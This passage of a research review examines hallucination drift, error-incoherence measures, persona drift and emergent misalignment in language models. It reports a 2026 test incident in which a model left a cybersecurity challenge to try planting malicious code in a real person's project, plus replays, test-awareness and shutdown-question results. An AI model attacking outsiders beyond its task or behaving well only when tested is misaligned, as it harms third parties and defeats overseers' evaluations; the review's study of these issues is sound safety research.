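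These figures are closer to the GPT-4o results than they seem. The difference between the two percentages is roughly the correlation between neighbouring claims, which is about 0.2 in most of these Qwen models and 0.1 in GPT-4o. In both cases, something other than the first error could explain the correlation. A model may be accurate about a musician's recordings but not her childhood, which would put several false claims next to each other. Errors would also tend to cluster if they became more common towards the end of an answer.

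False claims can still cluster when a model always takes its top-scoring token (temperature zero), even though the study's account of risk is about unlucky draws. On a subset of 32 prompts, the ratio was 1.43–2.14 at temperature zero, compared with 1.07–1.80 at temperature 1.

Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on later false claims in a consecutive series than on the first. The study concludes that the measure misses much of the snowballing. The drop may instead come from how the study adapted semantic entropy to single claims. It compared each claim with 25 other answers to the same prompt and sorted those answers into three groups, according to whether they supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. For example, if a biography says that an obscure musician won a school prize in 1987 and none of the other 25 answers mentions a prize, all 25 fall into the "neither" group. The entropy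 is then zero, even though the model invented the prize in only one run.

Later claims are often more specific, so other runs may be less likely to mention them. SelfCheckGPT would treat that absence as a sign of hallucination, because it checks only whether the other runs support a sentence. The lower semantic entropy is therefore weak evidence that models invent the same later claims in every run.

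### Reducing the risk

To test whether risk causes false claims, the study changed the model's probabilities while it was writing. The change took effect when the reference strongly preferred a token that the model underrated. It reduced the chance of tokens whose δ was far from the average, which lowered the variance while keeping the average δ the same. Over the rest of the answer, the share of unsupported claims fell by 35% to 74%:

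| Model | Unsupported without the change | Unsupported with the best version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 37% | 22% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 35% | 13% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22% | 9% |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 61% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 54% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 46% | 12% |

Answers stayed about the same length and contained roughly as many claims, so the models weren't just saying less. Increasing the variance didn't help the Qwen and OLMo models, which makes it less likely that just any disturbance would have worked. But the best timing and strength for each model were chosen after the results were known, and the study tested only 20 to 23 answers for each Qwen and OLMo model, so the true reductions are probably smaller.

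The method also gives the smaller model access to the reference's knowledge. Lowering the variance removes tokens to which the reference assigns almost no probability, and many of those will begin false claims. Keeping the average fixed also makes the reference's most probable tokens less likely, so the method doesn't simply copy the reference. The result is good evidence that occasional bad draws lead to many false claims, but identifying those draws required a stronger model. The study presents the reductions as an upper limit on what such control could achieve, not as a practical method.

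A second test applied the change only to the text between two consecutive false claims, and this prevented 21–60% of the second false claims. The study had selected these cases because the second claim was false, so any change that made the model write a new claim would have produced some true ones. In the earlier counts, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model followed a false claim with a true one half the time. The change prevented 33–39% of this model's second false claims, but generating the claims again without the change might have prevented at least as many.

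### Whether bigger models are less reliable

The study opens with the statement that "Bigger language models are less reliable." Its results for biographies by the Qwen3 models don't support this in the ordinary sense of the word. The figures for the end of an answer are calculated from its estimates for the start and the rise:

| Qwen3 model | Claims supported overall | False at the start | Rise | False at the end | Relative rise |
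|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9% | 90% | 3 points | 93% | 3% |
| 1.7 billion | 13% | 83% | 7 points | 90% | 9% |
| 4 billion | 28% | 57% | 24 points | 81% | 43% |
| 8 billion | 48% | 41% | 18 points | 58% | 44% |
| 14 billion | 67% | 22% | 15 points | 37% | 70% |
| 32 billion | 65% | 20% | 22 points | 43% | 110% |

Overall support mostly rises with model size. The headline depends on the last column, which divides the rise in the share of false claims by the share at the start. A model that starts with 97% of its claims false can worsen by at most 3% on this measure, because the share can't exceed 100%. One that starts at 13.8% could triple its share and still end with 41% of its claims false. From 4 billion parameters upwards, the rise in percentage points shows no clear trend. Even at the end of an answer, the 32-billion-parameter model's share of false claims is less than half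 the smallest model's.

The study's log-odds measure of drift, which has no ceiling, gives better evidence that drift increases with model size. On the broader set of prompts, the largest model in each of the three families had a steeper decline than the smallest. In biographies, however, this was true only of the Qwen family. The decline was shallower in the larger OLMo model than in the smaller one, and shallower in the largest Llama model than in the smallest. The Qwen biographies also contained only five to eight claims on average, so they provide little evidence about very long answers.

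Spataru and colleagues found almost the same drift score for Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. In the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that larger models completed many more turns before a mistake, although errors in the history still affected them. Larger models may lose more of their initial advantage as an answer proceeds, but they are more accurate than smaller ones throughout.

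### Hidden states as the context grows

If an accumulating context destabilises a model, its hidden states might change before its answers do. In *Shadows in the Attention*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, adding text to each question over 15 rounds. One series added relevant text with a few subtle errors, and the other added irrelevant or misleading text. At each round, they compared the final hidden state and the model's attention with those for the question alone.

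They report that hallucination and internal drift rise together and then level off after five to seven rounds. But hallucination rates were already high in the first round, so they had little room to rise. They went from 78–90% in the first round to 90–92% in the last with relevant text, and from 88–96% to 100% with irrelevant text. The detector counted an answer as hallucinated if it failed any one of three checks, one of which flagged any name or number missing from the reference answers.

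The hidden states don't follow the pattern consistently. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the distance from the original state rose from 0.16 to 0.23 with relevant text. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, it fell from 0.15 to 0.12 while the reported hallucination rate went up. The attention measures rise steadily, but a longer prompt spreads attention over more tokens whether or not the model is about to make a mistake. After one round, the divergence between the old and new attention patterns was 0.67, close to its maximum of 0.69, and it was almost identical in all six models.

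The scoring also seems faulty. From the seventh round onwards, all six models have the same score for similarity to the reference answers, to four decimal places. Different models wouldn't match this closely in every round, so the software may have been comparing the added text instead of the answers. These measurements can't support Wei and colleagues' inference that hallucinations "solidify" once attention settles. The measurements also compare prompts of different lengths, not the beginning and end of one answer.

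### The start of a false claim and the course of an answer

A rise in entropy is a reasonable sign that a false claim may be starting, but entropy is a poor guide to the decline in accuracy that follows. Spataru and colleagues compared several measures with the accuracy of 4,516 sentences from their Llama biographies and found almost no correlation for average token entropy. Entropy rises only briefly at the start of a false claim, which helps explain why. In the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it rose by about 0.8 for roughly one token, which adds only 0.03 to the average over a 25-token sentence.

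Disagreement between runs did better. A version of SelfCheckGPT that looks for similar sentences in newly sampled biographies had a correlation of −0.41 with accuracy, so sentences that the other samples didn't match were more often false. Spataru and colleagues used this score to cut each biography off when disagreement had risen by a set amount:

| Where the biography stops | Average number of facts | Accuracy |
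|---|---|---|
| At the maximum length | 44 | 45% |
| When the model rates ending the text among its top five options | 14 | 58% |
| When disagreement has risen by more than 50% | 13 | 68% |
| At the true drift point, which requires the correct answers | 10 | 82% |

They didn't compare this with cutting every biography off after 13 facts, and some of the gain probably comes from keeping only the opening. The ten-point advantage over the second method, which keeps about as many facts, suggests that disagreement also helps identify where accuracy falls.

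This seems to conflict with Nam and colleagues' finding that mistakes make later answers more consistent, but the two experiments restart the model at different points. In SelfCheckGPT, the model generates each new biography from the original prompt, so it can't copy mistakes from the first one. In Nam and colleagues' experiment, every run starts after the planted mistakes, so the model can copy them. If a biography invents a career in politics, new biographies may not mention politics, while continuations of the same text may all describe an election victory.

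Instability can therefore show both when drift starts and how it develops, but this takes different measures. A spike in entropy can mark the start of a false claim, though with many false alarms. Disagreement between an answer and others generated from scratch tracks the later decline in accuracy moderately well, at least in biographies written by one older model, and should work best when the model is running out of facts. Sampling several continuations of an answer that already contains a mistake is likely to miss the errors that build on it.

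## Whether misaligned behaviour varies between runs

When a model invents a political career for a musician, it is probably guessing because it lacks the facts. Misaligned behaviour has other causes, such as training that rewarded the wrong thing, so we can't assume that it varies between runs as a guess does. Sampling the same task several times could expose erratic misbehaviour, but it would miss a wrong goal that the model pursues consistently, because the runs would agree, as they do with stable factual errors.

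In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure whether failing models more often systematically pursue a goal that nobody intended or behave as a "hot mess", taking actions that serve no goal. They found that errors become less consistent the longer a model reasons or acts, and they take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

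### Dividing error into bias and variance

Statisticians divide error into bias, which is the same on every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Hägele and colleagues define error incoherence as the share that comes from variance:

error incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance).

It is 0 when every run fails in the same way, and close to 1 when the runs are right on average but differ from one another.

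The formula for bias and variance depends on the task. It is simplest for programming, where the researchers ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which automatic tests the resulting code passed. Count a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that a model passes a given test in a share p of its runs. Then

- the average squared error is 1 − p
- the average result is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)²
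- the variance is p(1 − p).

Dividing the variance by the error gives p, so error incoherence on a single test equals the pass rate. A model that always fails the test has an error incoherence of 0, and one that passes nine times in ten has 0.9. The same holds for any question with two possible answers if the researchers use squared error.

For multiple-choice questions, the main results use cross-entropy instead. A run's error is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives the right option. The bias is the error of the average prediction, which is the geometric mean of the runs' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. The variance is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the runs from that prediction. Suppose half the runs give the right one of two options a probability of 0.9 and the other half give it 0.1. The average error is ½ (0.11 + 2.30) = 1.20. The rescaled geometric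 mean gives each option 0.5, so the bias is 0.69. The remaining 0.51 is variance, and error incoherence is 0.51/1.20, or 0.42.

The two versions differ more when a model picks one option outright and assigns no probabilities. Cross-entropy would then be infinite for a wrong answer, so the researchers replace each zero with a tiny number (10⁻¹²). With two options, this gives:

| Right answers | Error incoherence, squared error | Error incoherence, cross-entropy |
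|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Nearly all the error on a question counts as incoherence under the cross-entropy version if the model chooses the right option more often than any other. Hägele and colleagues report similar trends for both versions.

### What a high or low score means

A score of 0 doesn't show that a model has a goal. A model that sabotages a program in every run scores 0, but so does one that always misremembers the same function name. A high score doesn't rule out deliberate sabotage either. A model that sabotages the program in one run out of ten scores 0.9 on squared error, even if each act of sabotage is deliberate and skilful.

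The score also doesn't measure how often a model fails. Hägele and colleagues chose a ratio to separate the type of error from its frequency. A model can therefore score as more incoherent after it improves. If it used to fail a test in every run and now passes it half the time, its score on that test rises from 0 to 0.5.

Averaging several runs reduces error incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance rather than bias. Researchers sampled 320 answers per question from OpenAI's o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. If bias and variance each account for half of the error in a single run, averaging ten runs cuts the total error by 45% and lowers error incoherence from 0.5 to 0.09, so nearly all the remaining error is systematic.

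### Errors that vary more as models reason longer

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released by the summer of 2025. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. The researchers asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and sampled three runs with each set. Some of the variance they measured therefore comes from changes in the prompt rather than random sampling.

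In every model, error incoherence was higher on questions with longer average reasoning. In programming, it rose with the number of actions. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell as reasoning got longer, so both bias and variance grew, but variance grew faster.

Harder questions could explain this, since models reason longer about them. To control for difficulty, the researchers split the runs on each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both halves, but error incoherence was much higher in the longer one. For example, if a model answering two yes-or-no questions always gets the first right and the second wrong in its short runs, its accuracy is 50% and its error incoherence, using squared error, is 0. If it gets each right half the time in its long runs, its accuracy is still 50%, but its error incoherence is 0.5.

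Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. So it seems to matter whether a model reasons at length because a developer allowed it more time or because it failed to settle on an answer.

### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy MMLU questions, but less consistent errors on the hardest questions, because variance fell more slowly with size than bias did. Larger models in Google's Gemma 3 family made more consistent errors on most groups of questions, and slightly less consistent errors only on the hardest. Reasoning length predicted how inconsistent the errors were better than model size did.

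The clearest evidence that larger models are less consistent comes from an artificial task. Hägele and colleagues trained models with 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a step-by-step procedure for finding the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models came closer to the right point on average, but the scatter of their individual attempts shrank much more slowly than their average error. The researchers conclude that these models learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably. However, all of the training data reflected the right objective, so the experiment can't show how a model behaves when its training rewards a wrong one.

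They also cite an earlier survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. The entities judged more intelligent were judged less coherent. The respondents may have called simple things coherent just because their behaviour is easy to describe.

### Questions about shutdown and survival

Most of these tests measure ability. The part closest to misalignment uses questions such as whether the model wants to survive or would accept changes to its goals. Each question has one option labelled "aligned", and choosing any other counts as an error.

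On questions about survival, error incoherence again rose with the length of the reasoning. The larger Claude Opus 4 also had less consistent errors than Sonnet 4. In the extreme case of one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between two options on almost every run. Results on other topics were noisier. The published charts omit topics with no noticeable trend, so they probably make the pattern look more regular than it is.

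The researchers also removed the options and let the models answer freely. They couldn't measure bias without a labelled answer to compare against, so they converted 30 answers per question into vectors and measured how widely these spread. Answers generally varied more after longer reasoning. But two acceptable answers can differ as much as an acceptable and an unacceptable one, so the spread doesn't measure error.

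These questions all ask a model what it would want or do, so an inconsistent answer about shutdown is weak evidence about how the model would behave if someone tried to shut it down.

### Objections to the hot mess account

The abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* now uses "error-incoherence" where an earlier version used "incoherence". Critics had argued that the original term suggested far more than the researchers had measured. The researchers accepted that it had caused confusion and revised the abstract to make the narrower meaning explicit. In ordinary use, an incoherent agent undermines its own plans or can't hold on to a goal. The researchers measured only whether errors differ from one run to the next, not how many errors a model makes or whether the errors within a single run fit together. A model that picked a different harmful goal in each run and pursued it competently would score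 high on error-incoherence.

A related objection concerns bias, the other half of the ratio. On a science question, bias mostly reflects missing knowledge or skill, while the worry about misalignment concerns what a capable model tends to do. A small model that consistently gets chemistry wrong isn't pursuing a goal, so a fall in that kind of bias is weak evidence about whether larger models will have wrong goals. The researchers reply that trends measured in small models have often held for much larger ones, and that they trust such trends more than thought experiments. That is a reasonable defence of measuring trends in general, but it doesn't show that harmful actions follow the same trend as errors on exam questions.

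Critics also doubt that high error incoherence should reassure anyone. Suppose a very capable model has a variance of 0.001 and a squared bias of 0.000001. Its error incoherence is 0.999 and it almost never fails, but it could pursue a harmful goal in a situation the test didn't cover. The researchers answer that high incoherence would still be preferable, because any unintended goal would be less likely to persist across runs and over time. They make an exception for goals that training itself instilled.

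A model that competently pursues a wrong goal would usually have little reason to behave differently from run to run, since it would choose whatever serves the goal best. Failures that vary between runs are therefore evidence against this kind of misalignment. The evidence is weak because unpredictability can itself be useful, as it is for a poker player who bluffs at random.

A model that behaves well only while it is being tested is a harder case. The researchers classify such a model's behaviour as bias, because it consistently brings about an outcome the developers don't want. That is true if the measurement includes the bad outcome. But during the test, the model would give the expected answers, and any errors left to measure would be ordinary slips, which might well vary between runs.

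Critics say the paper emphasises its results on model size selectively, because in most of the experiments larger models were as consistent as smaller ones or more so. The researchers reply that the balance depends on how much weight each experiment gets, and that two of their three kinds of evidence, the survey and the artificial task, show less consistency with greater intelligence. Those two are the furthest from language models in actual use. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues write more cautiously that greater scale doesn't reliably make errors more consistent, which fits the evidence better.

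The objection about length is that splitting runs into longer and shorter halves doesn't fully control for the nature of the question. Some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can support, so longer runs would end in more varied answers whichever model produced them. Uncertainty between answers may also cause both the long reasoning and the variation. The researchers don't appear to have answered this objection. The correlation between length and inconsistency still holds, but it is weaker evidence that long reasoning makes a model erratic.

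### An attack that recurred

Whether misaligned behaviour varies between runs can depend heavily on where the runs begin, as a real incident shows. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity challenge with internet access. In the most serious case, the model went outside the challenge and tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

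Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected outside people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. If each run counts only as acceptable or unacceptable, 79% were acceptable, so error incoherence using squared error is 0.79 and the misconduct was mostly erratic by that measure.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the institute then replayed the worst run in a simulation. They restarted it just before the attack, from a summary of the model's earlier work. They edited the summary to include up to 16 clarifications that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the model was on the real internet. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so the true rate is very likely at least 89%.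 When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

Error incoherence is 0 when measured from that point with the 16 clarifications. The comparison with the original runs is rough, because the nine runs included other kinds of unsanctioned action, but misconduct that occurred in a minority of complete runs became nearly certain once the model had begun carrying out a plan. A developer who samples from the middle of a bad run may see no disagreement between the samples, as with Nam and colleagues' planted mistakes.

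The model's mistaken reasoning was consistent too. When the researchers asked it whether the maintainer was real, it often argued that the maintainer was simulated as part of the exercise. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the tested models' answers, and all 15 supported that conclusion. The most common, which appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files. In 25 replays, the researchers repeated a question about the maintainer after each turn, and the model called the maintainer simulated more often as the task went on.

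Järviniemi and colleagues describe this as a form of motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that allow a model to finish its task. They stress that their evidence for the cause is indirect. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. If Järviniemi and colleagues are right, the incident belongs to the second category. Hägele and colleagues judged the second gap to be unimportant in their own tests, but warned that it could dominate in very capable models with badly chosen objectives.

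### How often other models misbehaved

The institute also built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the incident was a one-off. It ran each challenge two to five times per model and counted how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The last column below, calculated from these rates, gives the highest possible chance that the model would try this in only one of two runs of the same challenge, averaged over the challenges.

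| Model | Runs with an attempt | Two runs differ, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 2% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |

The true disagreement could be much lower. If Mythos 5's 60% means that it attacked in about six runs out of ten on every challenge, all five runs of a challenge would agree only about 9% of the time. But the runs would always agree if it attacked every time on 60 of the challenges and never on the other 40. The institute has the repeated runs needed to check this, but its report gives only the overall rates.

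The low rates of the newer Claude models may not reflect better alignment. These models suspected that they were in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement comes from this awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, repeated runs will agree and give false reassurance. GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated.

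### From the make-up of errors to a warning

Error incoherence describes known failures across a whole set of tasks, and calculating it requires the right answer, or at least a judgement about which behaviour was acceptable. To get a warning, a developer would instead run the model several times on a new task, measure how much the outputs disagree, and use that to estimate whether a given output is misaligned.

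Testing whether instability predicts misalignment would mean scoring many tasks by between-run disagreement, having people or a reliable program label each output as aligned or misaligned, and calculating an AUROC. No published study appears to have done this, although the corresponding claim about hallucination has been tested. Hägele and colleagues didn't test whether disagreement predicts misaligned answers. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often models misbehaved but don't use disagreement to predict it.

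The replays give a reason to doubt that disagreement between runs reliably predicts misalignment. With 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked every time, so no two runs differed in whether they attacked. Adding the instruction not to attack cut the attack rate to 12% but raised the chance that two runs would differ to 21%.

Disagreement between runs is a more promising signal when a model misbehaves only occasionally, as in the original 43 runs, but a developer may need many runs to see it. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't misbehave in any of ten runs. Repeating a task is also harder when the model acts instead of answering. It can't safely send an email or delete a file ten times, so the developer has to use a simulation, which the model may recognise.

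Actions are also harder to compare than answers. Semantic entropy can group replies by meaning without knowing which is correct, because a question about a date has few reasonable answers. Two runs of a cybersecurity challenge will use different commands in a different order even if both are harmless. A program has to recognise that one run attacked an outsider to tell that the two differ in an important way, and comparing them adds little once it has detected the attack.

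Comparing a model's actions with its answers to direct questions might reveal more than comparing its runs. In the replays, Mythos 5 often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm a real person. Several other models did the same. Mythos 5 behaved consistently across runs, but a developer could look for this mismatch without repeating the task. The result depends on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the other models they compared.

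## Whether drift in a model's character predicts harmful behaviour

A developer can also look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's hidden states. Some directions in hidden-state space correspond to traits such as malice or flattery, and the model's position along them can change during a conversation or after further training. Researchers call this change persona drift. In this section, "drift" means persona drift, not the fall in accuracy within an answer.

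Drift is different from instability. Suppose that a researcher scores a model after each turn of two conversations, where 10 is its usual helpful character and lower numbers are further from it:

| Turn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation A | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Conversation B | 10 | 7 | 11 | 8 | 10 |

Conversation A drifts at a constant rate, so extending a line through the two previous scores predicts each later score exactly, and the dynamics prediction error is zero. In conversation B, the model ends where it began, but the same method misses by 6.3 on average. If every run of conversation A drifts the same way, comparing runs won't reveal the drift either.

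Drift doesn't always lead towards harm. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes three models that were told to be sarcastic or cold and then talked for 100 turns. The sarcastic personas became less hostile and the cold ones warmer. These changes were a return to each model's default style, not "unsystematic instability".

### How researchers find a direction

*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, Anthropic, 2025) introduced a way to find the direction for a trait from a description in ordinary language. The model answers the same questions under opposite instructions, for example to flatter the user or to be honest. The researchers average the hidden states over each reply, then over each group of replies. The difference between the two group averages is the persona vector, v.

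Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, used this method to follow six traits in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They generated 400 replies per trait and discarded those that didn't express the intended trait clearly enough. At each turn they take the hidden state a at the last token of the user's message, before the model replies, and compute

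s = (a · v) / ‖v‖².

In two dimensions, if v is (2, 1) and the hidden state a is (3, 1), the score is 7/5 = 1.4. If a moves to (2, 3), the score is still 1.4, because the movement is at right angles to v. A hidden state can therefore fluctuate a lot without changing the score.

To check the scores, Karny and colleagues wrote instructions that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. A linear fit between score and level explained at least 90% of the variation for all six traits. This shows that the score tracks the level requested, which is easier than predicting misbehaviour that nobody requested. The method also doesn't suit every trait, as *Neural Transparency* (2025) found a notably weak relationship for a hallucination trait.

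The procedure can fail on some newer models. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to map 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Because gpt-oss-20b refused to write any replies as an "evil" character, there were no replies to average. A vector from a fine-tuned version of the model, which had been trained further on a smaller set of examples, worked instead. For the traits that matter most, a developer may need a misbehaving version of a model to find the direction.

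### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for one direction in a model's hidden states that measures how far the model has moved from its trained character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and give 1,200 replies per role. For each role that a model fully adopted, they averaged the hidden states. They then subtracted the mean of these averages from the average for the model's ordinary replies, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis.

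They then had other models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. All three models stayed close to the Assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it when users discussed emotional problems as if in therapy or questioned them about AI and self-awareness.

The latest user message explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's next position. Lu and colleagues conclude that position depends mainly on that message rather than on the model's previous position. Drift may therefore be a response to a user who keeps pushing in one direction more than a sign of instability inside the model. In one conversation, a model that had adopted a criminal persona moved back towards the Assistant end when the user asked ordinary practical questions.

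To test whether position predicts harm, the researchers combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions, which gave 2,750 opening turns. They recorded the model's position after each opening, then continued the conversation separately with each of 440 harmful questions. Openings that left the model further from the Assistant end were followed by more harmful replies, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52.

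A correlation of that size means position accounts for 15–27% of the variation in harm between openings. Predicting a single reply would be harder, since each opening's rate is an average over 440 questions. Models close to the Assistant end rarely gave harmful replies, but those far from it weren't always dangerous. For example, the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

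The experiment also measures position after one turn, so it doesn't test gradual drift. The instruction to play a demon could cause both the distant position and the harmful replies. The evidence linking gradual drift to harm consists of a few selected conversations. In one, Qwen moved steadily away from the Assistant end while it encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness.

### Keeping the model within its normal range

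Lu and colleagues tested causation by limiting how far the model could move. If v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed, their method replaces each hidden state h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If τ is 5, the formula adds 2 units along the axis to a state at position 3, bringing it to 5, and leaves a state at position 8 unchanged. The researchers call this activation capping. They set τ at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data, which is close to the average for ordinary replies. They applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

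Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona willing to help with harmful requests. It did not lower overall performance on four tests of ability. In replays of the case studies, the capped models also stopped encouraging delusions and isolation.

This is good evidence that position along the axis affects behaviour, but position probably isn't the only cause. Without capping, the three models gave harmful replies to these prompts 65–89% of the time. A 60% cut would leave about 26–35%, still well above the 0.5–4.5% for the same harmful questions without a persona. The researchers also chose the layers and the cap based on results from persona prompts, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

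Capping pulls back any state that falls below τ, whether it drifted there steadily or moved there suddenly. It doesn't reduce fluctuation above τ or in other directions. The experiment therefore supports the idea that the state's location matters, but gives no reason to think that erratic movement is harmful in itself.

### Drift without harm in newer models

Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, looked for drift in 23 newer models. They gave each model extracts from a real coding session of 1,242 turns, then asked it unrelated questions, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same questions after meaningless text of similar length. In 17 of the 23 models, the coding session lowered the score for how assistant-like the replies were by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3.

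The drift often appeared by the first point that Ding and colleagues measured and didn't keep growing. This seems to conflict with the stability that Lu and colleagues saw in coding conversations, but those conversations were much shorter, and Ding and colleagues scored the text of replies, not hidden states. In a typical change, a model named Python as its favourite language instead of saying it had no preferences. This departs from the model's trained character but isn't dangerous, so a monitor that treats all drift as a warning would raise many false alarms.

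### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also change a model's character. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that Betley, Tan and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a broader set of 48.

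As with the attack rates in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated challenges, an overall rate of 20% fits very different patterns:

| Pattern | Two runs of the same question differ | Questions with a misaligned answer in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Every question goes wrong in 20% of runs | 32% | 89% |
| One question in five goes wrong in every run | 0% | 20% |

In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) provide evidence that a model's answers to the same question can vary in harmfulness. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of bad data, including insecure code and risky financial advice, and asked each version 350 questions. Depending on the training data, 65–97% of the questions produced at least one harmful answer out of ten. For every version, the share was lower in a single run.

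Some of this increase could come from the model that judged the answers. If a judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful, it will flag about 18% of harmless questions at least once in ten runs. Cutoffs can also exaggerate variation. The scoring method that Betley and colleagues introduced counts an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. A model whose answers always score between 28 and 32 for alignment would appear to switch between good and bad behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the reported rate depends on both cutoffs.

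Some questions are also more likely than others to draw misaligned answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's hidden states on a question before the narrow training could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The share of misaligned answers therefore probably reflects both random variation among answers to the same question and differences between questions.

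None of this shows that disagreement between runs would identify the bad answers. If disagreement means only that one run gives a misaligned answer and the other doesn't, it can't be used to distinguish a mostly safe model from a mostly harmful one, because two runs differ 32% of the time whether 20% or 80% of answers are misaligned.

### Reading the change inside the model

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal change behind this behaviour. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They named one direction the "toxic persona" because it was active on text by morally questionable characters. The average increase in its activation over 44 prompts perfectly separated misaligned from aligned versions of GPT-4o.

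That result is partly circular, because the researchers found the direction by studying some of the same misaligned versions. A more informative test mixed good and bad training data. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, although the behavioural test found no misalignment at that level. Misbehaviour first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. The increased activity was therefore an early sign that more of the same data would be dangerous. It doesn't show that the versions trained on 5% bad data were themselves harmful, though the test may have missed rare cases.

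Other work found less advance warning. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven trait directions extracted before fine-tuning begins. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports that this method distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly, even on kinds of data it hadn't seen. However, Kaplan reports that it did so only at about the point when the replies became measurably misaligned.

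Nadaf provides stronger causal evidence. Before any harmful training, he identified a small set of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Removing them from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing randomly chosen directions had no effect. Adding the persona directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in its training data, so the method may have blocked learning more broadly than intended.

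### When the direction and the answers disagree

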